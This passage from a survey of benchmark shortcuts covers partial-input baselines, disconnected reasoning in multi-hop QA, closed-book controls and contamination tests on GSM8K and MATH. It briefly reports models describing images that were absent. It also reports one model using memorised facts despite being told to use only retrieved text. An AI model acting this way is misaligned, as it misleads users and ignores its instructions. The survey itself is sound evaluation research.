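| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. In the extreme version, where the items contain only code words, a model that sees only one part can score at most 33.3%, while a model that sees both can score 100% by memorising nine combinations.

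The effect is milder in SNLI itself. Feng and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%. The 4.5-point rise equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". Children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it, so the model learned to answer "contradiction". The model never saw the full premise, so its answer is not an inference from the premise, though one could call it a sensible guess about photographs.

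On StrategyQA, a question-only baseline likewise cannot detect any hints in the workers' choice of supporting paragraphs. A paragraph-only baseline would detect hints that work without the question, but it would miss any that depend on seeing the question and paragraphs together.

### Whether models use the shortcut that a dataset offers

A high partial-input score shows that a model could do well while ignoring part of the input. Gururangan and colleagues argued that models trained on SNLI do rely heavily on artefacts. They called a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. The best of three models given the full input scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

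The drop is large, but a model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored about zero on the hard items. This model scored 72.7% on them, so it must have used something else, which could be the premise or subtler patterns in the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, separated the two possibilities by editing the premise but not the hypothesis. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. They chose items whose original label a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had predicted correctly, because these are the most likely to contain artefacts.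 A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get most of the edited items wrong.

They edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each change of label. The full RoBERTa model, which scored 91% on the ordinary test set, did as follows:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy on edited items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
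| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

The average is about 73%. The word-counting model scored only 16% when given both sentences, so the edits had not simply added new giveaway words. RoBERTa scored about 75% on another 300 items from a related task, judging whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe their accuracies as consistently above 70%, but one was 42%. With 50 items, that figure could be off by 14 points either way, but it is still far below the others. When a neutral hypothesis became entailed, the model was wrong more often than right, perhaps because wording typical of neutral hypotheses outweighed the new premise. So the model used the premise, but not reliably enough to overcome every artefact.

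This does not contradict Feng and colleagues. A partial-input score shows how well a dataset can be answered with part of the input missing. Finding out how a particular model answers requires testing that model on the full input.

### Answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone

Large language models can beat the majority baseline on partial-input tests without training on the dataset. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, using prompts with 5 to 25 worked examples. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

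Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations.

To test for memorisation, they restored the question but made the options useless, by leaving them blank, removing them or filling all four with the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well. Accuracy rose above the majority baseline only once, and barely. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the exact items with their answer letters, but weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because a model that had memorised the text of the right answer could recognise it among the original options and still fail all three versions.

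**Patterns in the options.** A model may find an option likely on its own, or it may compare the options, for example by picking the one even number among odd ones. To tell these apart, the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted several options including the right one, they scored it as a random choice among those, so accepting two earned half a point. Rejecting all four earned a quarter of a point. On ARC (school science) and MMLU (mostly academic subjects), models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time.

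In one test, the model saw only the answer options, wrote a question to fit them, and then answered that question. Given four statements about rubber, such as that it is a nonconductor, a model called Falcon wrote a question about why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes. The original question was why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves. On ARC and MMLU, models did about as well this way as when they answered directly from the options. The researchers read 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option, and in 42% of them its question meant the same as the original.

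The researchers also trained T5, an older and smaller model, on the options alone, which helps to separate artefacts from knowledge. T5 scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but no better than the majority baseline on ARC. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style probably reveal many of the answers. ARC seems to have fewer such patterns, or at least none that T5 could learn, so the larger models' success there more likely comes from knowledge of science.

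The 2025 follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, covers 12 newer models. GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right from the options alone, where random guessing gives about 25%. Writing out reasoning before answering significantly raised options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question.

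The researchers read 180 of these written chains of reasoning. Some relied on shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but most recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. On ARC, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if its answer was wrong. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, though these chains passed three standard checks. The researchers also could not rule out that leaked test items contributed to the models' success.

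Reading a model's reasoning chains can also show how to repair a question. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

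### Measuring a clue in bits

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, not how sure the model was. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure that takes confidence into account. Usable information is the amount by which an input lowers a given type of model's uncertainty about the answer. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its uncertainty on that item is −log₂ p bits. That is 0 bits if the model is certain and right, 1 bit if it gives the answer a probability of one half, and more if it leans the wrong way. Then

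usable information = average uncertainty without the input − average uncertainty with it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model with the input and one without, and compare them on items that neither has seen.

Take an invented yes/no dataset with equal numbers of each answer. Without any input, the best a model can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose that, given the question, it is always 80% sure of its answer and is right 80% of the time. Its average uncertainty is then

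0.8 × (−log₂ 0.8) + 0.2 × (−log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits,

and the question contains about 0.28 bits of usable information. Now take another model that is certain of 60% of the answers, always correctly, and has no idea about the rest. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its uncertainty is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits, so for this model the question contains 0.6 bits.

The same calculation works for supporting facts. If they make the first model 95% sure and right 95% of the time, its uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits, so the facts add 0.44 bits to what the question provided. The question raises accuracy twice as much as the facts do (30 points against 15), but the facts provide more bits because they remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

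For SNLI's three labels, the most an input can provide is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured these averages with BERT:

| Input | Entailment (bits) | Neutral (bits) | Contradiction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

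The hypothesis alone provides about half as much information about the label as the premise and hypothesis together. The premise alone provides almost none, as expected, because workers wrote a hypothesis for every label to go with each premise. Shuffling the words removes little of the information, so BERT could have done most of this task without using grammar.

An item's value is negative when the input makes the model less confident in the recorded answer. Some of the items with the lowest values had wrong labels, so the measure could also help find doubtful answers in StrategyQA.

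Measuring information in bits does not solve the problem that Feng and colleagues raised. In their code-word dataset, each part of the input alone contains 0 bits about the label and the two together contain 1.58, the same as if the model had to reason from both. The measure also depends on the type of model. An encrypted text contains as much information as the original, but a model that cannot decrypt the text can use none of that information.

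### Visual benchmarks without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks of questions about pictures and videos, three of them medical. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The models often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description, which the paper calls a mirage.

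The 70% to 80% figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it isn't corrected for guessing. On a yes/no test, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Guessing accounts for less of the ratio on benchmarks with more answer options, but the ratio still isn't the share of questions that can be answered from the text alone.

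In their other experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test items. The researchers attribute the result to hidden cues in the wording and structure of the questions. The model may also have learned which findings are common, which is real medical knowledge but cannot replace looking at the X-ray.

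GPT-5.1 also scored lower when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they did not mention that the image was missing. A low score from a model asked to guess may therefore understate how much it can answer without the evidence.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) show that an overall figure can conceal large differences between kinds of images. Across ten kinds, including X-rays and scanned documents, seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points. At least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. Five independent random guessers would meet this lenient criterion on 76% of four-option questions.

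Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to decline when the image was blank or did not match the question. Before this training, the models answered new questions as though they had a valid image 45% to 88% of the time. Afterward, they did so 3% to 18% of the time, but they sometimes declined when the image was valid. One model did this 3.5% to 25% of the time, depending on the training run.

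## Answering two-step HotpotQA questions in one step

The tests above remove a whole kind of input, such as the question, the passage or the image. With a multi-hop question, a tester can instead remove one supporting paragraph and leave the other. A model that still answers correctly may have read the remaining paragraph carefully, but it has not connected two paragraphs.

Researchers developed this test on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset that Liang and colleagues compared with StrategyQA. Their HotpotQA model did worse without the supporting paragraphs, so it used them, but the drop doesn't show whether it needed both paragraphs at once.

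Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowdworkers for *HotpotQA*. Each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and had to ask a question that required both. For most questions, one article links to the other, and the linked subject acts as a bridge. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, one must first identify him as Thom Yorke. The other questions compare two similar things, such as two basketball players.

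In the usual version of the test, a model receives ten paragraphs. Two support the answer, and eight are distractors that a search picked because they share words with the question. The dataset's makers tried to keep easy questions out of the test. They checked samples from the workers who wrote the most questions, and if a worker's questions mostly needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions to the training set. By their count, 92% of the development questions (a public set for checking models) are multi-hop.

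### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it cannot combine information from different paragraphs. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score.

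This model had an F1 of 67.1 on the development set. The best full model on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.8 on the hidden test set, so combining paragraphs seemed to add less than three points.

One of the questions shows how this is possible. It asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, was meant to protect. The intended steps are:

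1. Which animal does the reserve protect? (The bonobo, according to the paragraph on the reserve.)
2. What was the bonobo formerly called? (The pygmy chimpanzee, according to the paragraph on the bonobo.)

The search for distractors matched the words "Réserve Naturelle", so the other eight paragraphs describe French-named reserves, a village in Provence and some Caribbean islands. Two of them mention goats and tortoises, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal, and it gives a former name. A reader can therefore find the answer without knowing what the Lomako reserve protects.

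Min and colleagues also shortened each question to five words, beginning with its question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". The model's F1 fell only to 52.1, so it needed little more from many of the questions than the type of answer required.

People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions with an F1 of 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. Others reached 82.1 without the supporting paragraph that lacked the answer. The experiment did not check whether some of them already knew the missing fact, as they may have.

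To find out why one paragraph was enough, the researchers examined 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question and its ten paragraphs require | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both supporting paragraphs | 27 |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak (mostly no other candidate of the right type) | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8 |
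| Unclear, because the recorded answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

For example, one question in the third group is which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to answer the question.

These figures are compatible with the 92% reported in the HotpotQA paper, because a question worded in two steps can be answerable in one, depending partly on the ten paragraphs supplied with it. The bonobo question, for example, would be harder with the same wording if the paragraphs also described nine other animals.

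Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. When a question required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model did about as well as guessing. It did better on questions like which of two writers came from England, because one writer's paragraph can settle that. HotpotQA's makers foresaw this problem, so they also had workers write yes/no questions, such as whether two bands come from the same country. So although the yes/no format makes guessing easier, it can also make a question harder to answer from one paragraph.

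Min and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset with better distractors. For each question, they chose the eight paragraphs that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after retraining on distractors of this kind. So even if distractors lower one model's score, a model trained on similar ones may still answer without connecting paragraphs.

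### Measuring how much of a score needs no connection

The single-paragraph model shows that a model can do well on HotpotQA without connecting facts, but not that full models actually work that way. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that can be run on any model. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, which means finding an answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another. For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test works as follows:

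1. Remove the first supporting paragraph, keep the second and the distractors, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put the first paragraph back, remove the second, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Take the answer with the higher confidence and score it against the recorded answer.
4. Compare this with the model's score when it has all ten paragraphs, and count the lower of the two scores as disconnected reasoning.

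The result of step 4, averaged over all questions, is the part of the model's score that it could have gotten without connecting the paragraphs. When a question has three or more supporting paragraphs, the tester tries every way of dividing them into two groups (three ways for three paragraphs, seven for four) and counts the best result.

On the bonobo question, a model would probably answer "pygmy chimpanzee" with high confidence in step 1, where it still has the bonobo paragraph. In step 2 it has only paragraphs about reserves, islands and a village, so its confidence should be low. The combined answer is then correct, even though the model never had both supporting paragraphs at once.

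Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model from 2019. Its F1 on HotpotQA was 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points depended on having both paragraphs together. It could get the other 54.4 points, about three quarters of the score, through disconnected reasoning. A much simpler model from the original HotpotQA paper earned roughly as many points by connecting paragraphs as XLNet did, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement came from better disconnected reasoning.

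A model unused to missing paragraphs could score lower in the test, which would make its reasoning look more connected than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the test after training XLNet on 1% and 5% of the altered questions, and the results hardly changed. They also ran the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same whether or not it was given both paragraphs together.

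The test detects only one kind of shortcut, so the 17.5 points can't all be attributed to sound reasoning. A model could also use a superficial clue that appears only when both paragraphs are present, like the code words in Feng and colleagues' dataset.

The test can also wrongly count connected reasoning as disconnected. If a model has memorized that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos, it can connect this fact with the bonobo paragraph even after the tester removes the other paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters much more for current models because they have memorized far more than XLNet had.

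Another check is to ask about each step separately. Tang and others did this for bridge questions and found that models often gave the right final answer but got one of the steps wrong, as described in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022).

### Building questions that resist the shortcut

The same four researchers then built a dataset meant to make disconnected reasoning fail. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explain the problem with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a model gets any one step right, and r the chance that it gets the last step right without the earlier answers. If the steps are independent, then

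success by reasoning through k steps = pᵏ

success by skipping to the last step = r.

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.8, reasoning answers 64% of two-step questions correctly but only 41% of four-step ones. A shortcut that is right half the time (r = 0.5) therefore does worse than reasoning on two-step questions but better on four-step ones. Adding steps makes a dataset harder, but it makes the dataset a better test of reasoning only if r is also low.

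To keep r low, the researchers started with single-step questions from five existing datasets and joined those in which one answer appears in another question. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They then took several precautions:

- They kept a pair only if trained models usually failed the first question without a paragraph and the second with the linking name blanked out. In the example, the second question becomes "Who succeeded ___?", and the models received the right paragraph along with nine distractors. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.
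- They kept single-step questions, their answers and their paragraphs from appearing in both the training and the test data.
- They gave each question 20 paragraphs, with distractors drawn from paragraphs that support other questions, so that a supporting paragraph would not stand out.

Crowdworkers turned the chains into natural questions, which gave 24,814 questions of two to four steps. The table shows F1 scores on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with training sets of about equal size:

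| Input | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question and one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question, supporting paragraphs never together | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People, with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

The HotpotQA column shows why a one-step test is useful in addition to a test with no evidence. The question alone gives an F1 of 19.6, so most of the dataset does require evidence, but a single paragraph raises the score by 45 points. If we compared only no evidence with full evidence, we would attribute those points to the supporting facts as a whole and could easily mistake them for the result of multi-step reasoning.

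Scores on MuSiQue are much lower, partly because it was harder for every model. The kind of model used for the disconnected test scored 47.3 on MuSiQue when given all the paragraphs, and disconnected reasoning could still reach 80% of that score, the same proportion as on 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue's advantage is that people score 40 points higher than disconnected reasoning on it, compared with only 16 points higher on HotpotQA.

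A second version of MuSiQue makes the shortcut even less effective. It pairs each question with a copy that lacks the text needed for one of the steps, and a model gets credit only if it identifies which of the two can be answered and answers it correctly. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3, compared with 34.8 for the best full model.

The precautions lowered scores considerably. Without the filter on pairs, the single-paragraph score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random division into training and test questions, it rose to 85.1, and a model that saw only the paragraphs, not the question, scored 69.5. The same single-step questions and answers then appeared in both sets, so a model could learn them in training. Even the careful division missed a few repeats. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which still uses MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions as a test, excludes 22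 training questions because they match a development question or one of its steps.

### Models that may need no paragraph

MuSiQue's filter rejected first-step questions that models of the time could answer from memory. Like StrategyQA's filter, it could not remove questions that only later models would be able to answer this way. Researchers who work on search therefore often add a closed-book control, in which the model gets the question but no documents. This is the same measurement as no-evidence accuracy on StrategyQA, except that most of these questions have open-ended answers, so a random guess is almost never right.

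*From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) ran the control with GPT-5 mini on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) ran it on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The first reports the share of correct answers and the second reports F1, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Benchmark | Model | Without documents | With search |
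|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HotpotQA | GPT-5 mini | 67 | 86 |
| | LOONG, comparing companies | GPT-5 mini | near 0 | 63 |
| | BrowseComp+ | GPT-5 mini | near 0 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | HotpotQA | GPT-4o mini | 39.7 | 69.9 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-4o mini | 28.8 | 71.4 |
| | MuSiQue | GPT-4o mini | 21.7 | 50.6 |
| | MuSiQue | GPT-5 | 37.6 | – |

GPT-5 mini answered two thirds of the HotpotQA questions from memory, and search raised its score by only 19 points. It answered almost nothing from memory on LOONG, whose questions are about figures in company filings, or on BrowseComp+, whose questions are long puzzles with clues in several web documents.

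MuSiQue falls in between, and its position depends on the model. In 2021, a model that saw only the question had an F1 of 4.6. GPT-5 scored 37.6 without any documents, which is about what disconnected reasoning achieved in 2021 with the paragraphs supplied. When GPT-5 had to write search queries for the later steps, it often filled in linking names that the search had not found. Kim and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o mini for their main experiments partly for this reason.

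A high closed-book score on HotpotQA, like one on StrategyQA, does not show that a model skipped the steps. Some of the score may come from the model having memorized questions, since HotpotQA's training and development answers have been public since 2018.

### What a closed-book control misses

A score near zero without documents is also easy to misread. Some LOONG questions ask which of several named companies had the highest revenue. Guessing randomly among three companies would be right about a third of the time, so a model that scores near zero has probably declined to choose.

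When search had returned some text, GPT-5 mini sometimes chose the right company without having all the figures. Chen and colleagues found that in 70% of these cases, a retrieved passage named that company, so the model could pick it without comparing the figures. In the other 30%, the model had neither the name nor the figures and guessed correctly. The closed-book control did not reveal this shortcut, because it appears only when the model has part of the evidence.

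They found the same pattern on HotpotQA when the search missed part of the evidence. In 76% of the cases they attribute to shortcuts, the answer appeared in a single retrieved passage. In the other 24%, the search never found the last fact, and the model supplied it from memory despite instructions to use only the retrieved text.

Newer benchmarks try to prevent both shortcuts with longer chains and more obscure facts. For *LAKEQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators write questions over a collection of about 40 million documents, with each step requiring the previous answer. One question starts with the neighbourhoods bordering Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, moves on to their elementary schools and the schools' class sizes, and ends with the school that reported the fewest violent incidents. Even with search tools, GPT-5.2 gave the exact recorded answer to only 18.4% of the questions.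 The model can hardly be answering many of them from memory, but its low score mostly reflects failures to find the right documents, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could connect them.

The one-step test and the closed-book control work best together for models that have memorized many of the facts. A tester could first ask GPT-5, without documents, which animal the Lomako reserve protects. If it can't name the animal but still answers the full question from the bonobo paragraph alone, it has almost certainly taken the shortcut. If it can name the animal, the tester can't tell whether the same answer came from the shortcut or from sound reasoning.

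Applying the one-step test to StrategyQA would require a further correction for guessing. Suppose a model always reasons correctly when it has both facts and guesses at random when one is missing. It would score 100% on the full input and about 50% on the disconnected test, so half of its score would count as disconnected reasoning, even though it used none. If the answers were open-ended, the same model would score close to zero on the disconnected test.

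## Telling memorised answers from reasoning on GSM8K and MATH

A model can also answer correctly because it remembers the published test item. Mathematics benchmarks allow the cleanest check for this. A tester can replace the numbers in a word problem with others of similar size, which keeps the steps the same but changes the answer, so a remembered answer will be wrong. The model can rarely guess correctly because it has to produce a number. The new numbers also don't contradict anything the model knows, unlike the premise that a pear is denser than water.

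Most of this work uses GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

### A fresh set matched to GSM8K

One can also write new questions of the same kind instead of editing old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Before writing each one, they saw three GSM8K problems with the required number of steps. Other annotators then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team dropped any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. After a further review, the team also dropped some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

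The team checked how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K in three ways. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Only 14 people took part, so GSM1k could still be slightly harder. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K appeared did about equally well on both sets, though such models solve few problems in either.

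In results from 2024, the models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the pattern. The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

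The lack of a drop doesn't mean that the strongest models had never seen GSM8K. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the published questions and can solve a share r of any questions, old or new, by reasoning. If the two are independent, then

published score = m + (1 − m) × r

fresh score = r

gap = m × (1 − r).

A model that solves 95% of new problems and remembers a quarter of the old answers would score only 1.25 points higher on the old problems. With about 1,300 test questions in GSM8K and 1,205 in GSM1k, chance alone could produce a gap that small. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that the company kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone.

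A drop doesn't prove memorisation either. To estimate whether models had trained on GSM8K's test questions, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to their text. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model to score reasoning steps, and this scoring may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability but hardly dropped at all. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

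Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by collecting similar problems or keeping the version that scores best on it. Braun adds that GSM1k may be harder than GSM8K in some way nobody controlled for, and proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using features unrelated to memorisation.

Drops still appear in newer models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 2 to 7 points for the SDAR-Chat models. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 86.1% on GSM8K to 82.6% on GSM1k, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. It scored 75.9% on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by changing numbers or adding irrelevant information. Some of those changes make the problems harder, so memorisation can't account for all of the 10.2-point drop from GSM8K.

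A new test set also becomes less useful over time. Zhang and colleagues first kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so models developed since then may have been trained on it.

### Changing the numbers and suppressing the written steps

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, combine changed numbers with direct answering. They compare three versions of each question. In one example, the question is how many pages each book in a stack has on average:

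| Version | Wording | Height of stack (inches) | Pages per inch | Books | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack's books | 12 | 80 | 6 | 160 |
| Reworded | Maria's tomes | 12 | 80 | 6 | 160 |
| Changed | Emily's notebooks | 15 | 90 | 5 | 270 |

One language model wrote the changed questions, and two others had to agree that each new solution was correct. People then checked 100 changed questions from each benchmark. They found 99 from each correct, and judged 93 from GSM8K and 94 from MATH to be as hard as the originals.

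To stop an open model from writing steps, the researchers begin its response with a phrase introducing the final answer, so it writes the answer next. For closed models, they add an instruction to give only the answer.

They first tried the method on questions the models had certainly seen. The makers of Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math report training on the training questions of both GSM8K and MATH, which is what those questions are for. GSM1k served as the unseen comparison, because it appeared after both models' training data ended. The table gives accuracy without written steps:

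| Model | Questions | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH, training | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, training | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, training | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math lost 6 points on MATH when only the wording changed and another 12 when the numbers changed too. About two thirds of its advantage on familiar questions therefore remained after rewording, which suggests the model had linked the content of a question to its answer rather than only memorising the exact words. Older detectors are much more sensitive to wording. One that looks for unusually probable text scored MATH at 0.73 in its original wording and 0.19 when reworded.

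The gap formula gives a rough estimate of m, the share of answers the model remembered. With r = 0.313 and a gap of 18 points, m is about 26%. If the model sometimes gives a remembered answer to a changed question, its score on the changed questions is lower than r, and m could be as low as 18%.

The changed questions might be harder to do without writing out the steps. The people who compared them judged overall difficulty, which may differ from the difficulty of doing the sums in one go. The GSM1k rows are better evidence against this, because changing the numbers in those unseen questions made little difference. But the sample had at most 500 questions, so a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

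Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on reworded versions of half the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. On 1,000 problems from that half, the model then correctly answered 26.7% of the originals and 16.7% of the changed versions. On the half it had not seen, its accuracy on the originals and the changed versions did not clearly differ.

### From a p-value to a confidence score

Lan and colleagues turn the gap into a number they call contamination confidence. They first compute a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model has no real advantage on the originals. For p below 1/e, or about 0.37, they then calculate

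B = 1/(−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B/(B + 1).

For larger p, B is 1 and the confidence is 0.5, which means there is no evidence of contamination. B is an upper limit on how many times more probable the results are with contamination than without it. For example, if p = 0.0001, then ln p is about −9.21, B is 1/(2.718 × 0.0001 × 9.21), or about 399, and the confidence is 399/400, or about 0.998.

At the conventional threshold of p = 0.05, confidence in contamination is at most 71%, assuming that contamination was as likely as not before the test. If the tester had initially put the chance at 10%, the same p-value would raise it to at most 21%.

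The gap is a better guide to how severe contamination is than the score, though Lan and colleagues present the score as a measure of both severity and likelihood. The score depends heavily on the number of questions. In the Omni-MATH experiment, a gap of 10 points gave a confidence of 0.794 with 100 questions and 1.000 with 1,000.

The evidence is much weaker on the test questions, which are the ones that matter for a published score. MATH-500 is a 500-question test set drawn from MATH:

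| Model | GSM8K test: original / changed (%) | Confidence | MATH-500: original / changed (%) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7 / 28.1 | 0.617 | 34.0 / 32.4 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3 | 27.8 / 27.1 | 0.501 | 29.4 / 26.0 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 / 53.0 | 0.855 | 38.0 / 32.9 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9 / 53.7 | 0.550 | 39.6 / 37.6 | 0.549 |

The gap is 18 points on MATH's training questions but only 1.6 points on its test questions. A finer measure still shows a difference on MATH-500, with a confidence above 0.998. Qwen2.5-Math gave the first token of the correct answer an average probability of 0.356 on the original questions and 0.269 on the changed ones. The model may have seen some of the test questions, or the original answers may be numbers that are common in mathematics problems. On the unseen half of Omni-MATH, the same measure gave a confidence of only 0.618, which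 counts against the second explanation.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 answered more than half of the changed GSM8K questions correctly without writing any steps. The questions were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and guessing a number rarely works. This is strong evidence that models can carry out several steps internally. However, a GSM8K problem supplies all the quantities, while StrategyQA also requires a model to recall the facts it needs.

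### Why written steps hide the difference

When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its steps, it scored 95.8% on original GSM8K training questions, 94.6% on reworded ones and 96.2% on changed ones. The difference between the original questions and the other versions had disappeared, although the model had trained on the originals.

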